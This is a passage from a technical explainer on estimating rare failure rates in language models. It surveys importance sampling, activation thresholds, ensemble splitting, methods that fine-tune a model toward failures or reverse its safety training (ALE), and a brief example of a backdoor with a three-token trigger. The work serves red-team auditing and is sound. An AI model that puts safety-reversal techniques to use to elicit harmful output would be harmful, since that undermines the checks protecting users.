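Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also drew inputs at random, but studied a much simpler event, in which a particular token is a model's top choice for the next token. They used eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and three small models with one, two and four layers. They ran more than four billion random inputs per model and distribution to get reference probabilities, then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited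 to about 65,536 model calls, too few to expect even one hit from random sampling.

The paper's most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a changed distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. If an input that triggers the event is 50 times as likely under the new distribution, it counts as a fiftieth of a hit. One version separately raised the probability of each token that made the event more likely. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured inputs where the target token had a high logit (the model's raw score for that token).

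A third method split the activations from random inputs into two parts and recombined them as if the parts were independent, which turned 65,536 samples into over four billion artificial ones. It did not search for inputs that caused the failure.

The published errors imply that on the four-layer model, the random walk was typically off by a factor of 5, changing tokens separately by 7 and recombination by 9. Giving the same answer for every target would be off by a factor of 14. The methods' errors would be larger if Wu and Hilton had not first adjusted the estimates using the reference probabilities. On the one-layer model, changing tokens separately worked better than the random walk. Wu and Hilton think the random walk did better on the four-layer model because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

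*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applied rising thresholds to the same benchmark. The method changes the model's activations instead of its inputs, and its score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. When this margin is above zero, the target is the model's top choice.

For the rarest targets, Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods often found no hits and gave estimates of zero. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The new method was less biased, and its average squared error on a logarithmic scale was lower than recombination's for all three models. Recombination did better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety auditor might.

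Even the reference values are uncertain for failures this rare. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, four billion samples contain only about four hits, so the estimate has a relative standard error of about 48%. The new method's results also depend on how well a fitted distribution describes the activations, and an activation that passes the threshold may not correspond to any prompt. A red team could use the method to estimate how common a failure is, but might still have no example of it.

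### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Other recent methods look for rare answers to a fixed prompt that the team already has. They estimate that prompt's elicitation probability, so they don't help the team choose which prompts to test.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to compare them. Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each standing for 1% of the probability, and only one seems to be heading towards a failure. The program might replace it with ten copies, each standing for 0.1%, and drop some of the others while passing their probability to similar answers. The copies then continue independently. The estimated probability of failure is correct on average however the program groups the answers, but the method saves work only if the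 grouping helps predict which answers will fail.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, then corrects the count by importance sampling. In the tests that were easiest to verify, with events of probability 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. Those events were the appearance of particular tokens, which is much simpler than harmful advice.

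The third method, from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), needs versions of a model from before and after safety training. It reverses the change that training made to the token probabilities and keeps going in that direction until failures are common enough to count. It then uses the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how fast the failure rate falls as the probabilities return to those of the trained model. In one example, the failure was a line of code that could leak a secret through its running time. A batch of 1,024 answers generated with the altered probabilities contained 124 failures, enough to estimate rates that had taken hundreds of thousands of answers to measure directly. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

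### When there is no slope to follow

All these methods need a signal that changes before the failure occurs. RARETRAP uses the length or repetitiveness of the answer, Parulekar and Liu use the gap between logits, and ALE uses a series of altered models in which the failure gradually becomes more common. In Iterative Unalignment, the failure can be yes-or-no, but the method then needs a separate numerical score to guide the training.

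The ideal signal for a partial answer would be its chance of ending in failure. As Yang and colleagues point out, before the first token that chance is the probability the team is trying to estimate. Calculating it by adding up the probabilities of every continuation that fails is impossible, since even ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary allow about 10⁴⁷ sequences. Training another model to predict failures would require examples of failures, which the team lacks.

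The device with 50 switches shows how much the signal matters. It fails when at least 45 switches are on, which happens in about two of every billion random settings. If it displays how many switches are on, the tenth of the first 1,000 settings closest to failure have about 30 or more on. The thresholds rise from there, and the whole procedure takes roughly 8,200 tests.

If the device shows only "pass" or "fail", all of the first 1,000 settings will almost certainly pass with the same score. There is then no worst tenth, so the program has to pick 100 settings arbitrarily. A threshold equal to the shared score excludes nothing, so the chains sample from the original distribution. This is worse than ordinary random search because each test resembles the one before. The chance of finding a failure in 8,200 tests is at most nv, or about 1 in 58,000. If the program still multiplies by a tenth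 at every step, its estimate keeps shrinking for no reason.

Ties like these occurred in RARETRAP's tests, even though answer length is a graded score. When Qwen3-14B was its own surrogate and the generator used 100 numbers, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens. The search eventually reached answers of 20,003 tokens, but the researchers reported no probability for that run. They acknowledge that ties can bias the estimates and that their program doesn't correct for this.

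A more detailed score doesn't help if it is unrelated to the failure. For example, if a backdoor responds only to its exact three-token trigger, a judge may still score ordinary refusals slightly differently, so the program will always find a worst tenth. But those prompts are no more likely than others to be close to the trigger, so exploring around them is no better than drawing new prompts.

Wu and Hilton mention an extreme case, the SHA-256 hash, which turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but if we treat the hash as random, we can easily estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A method that estimates a probability without finding examples might therefore succeed where every search fails, but it needs a good model of how the system behaves.

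After the first step, a team can quickly check whether the score is guiding the search. About a tenth of new random prompts should exceed the first threshold. If slightly changed versions of the worst 100 prompts exceed it no more often than that, the score isn't guiding the search. A higher share shows only that similar prompts get similar scores. A search for harmful answers could still be moving towards prompts that just make the model sound rude.
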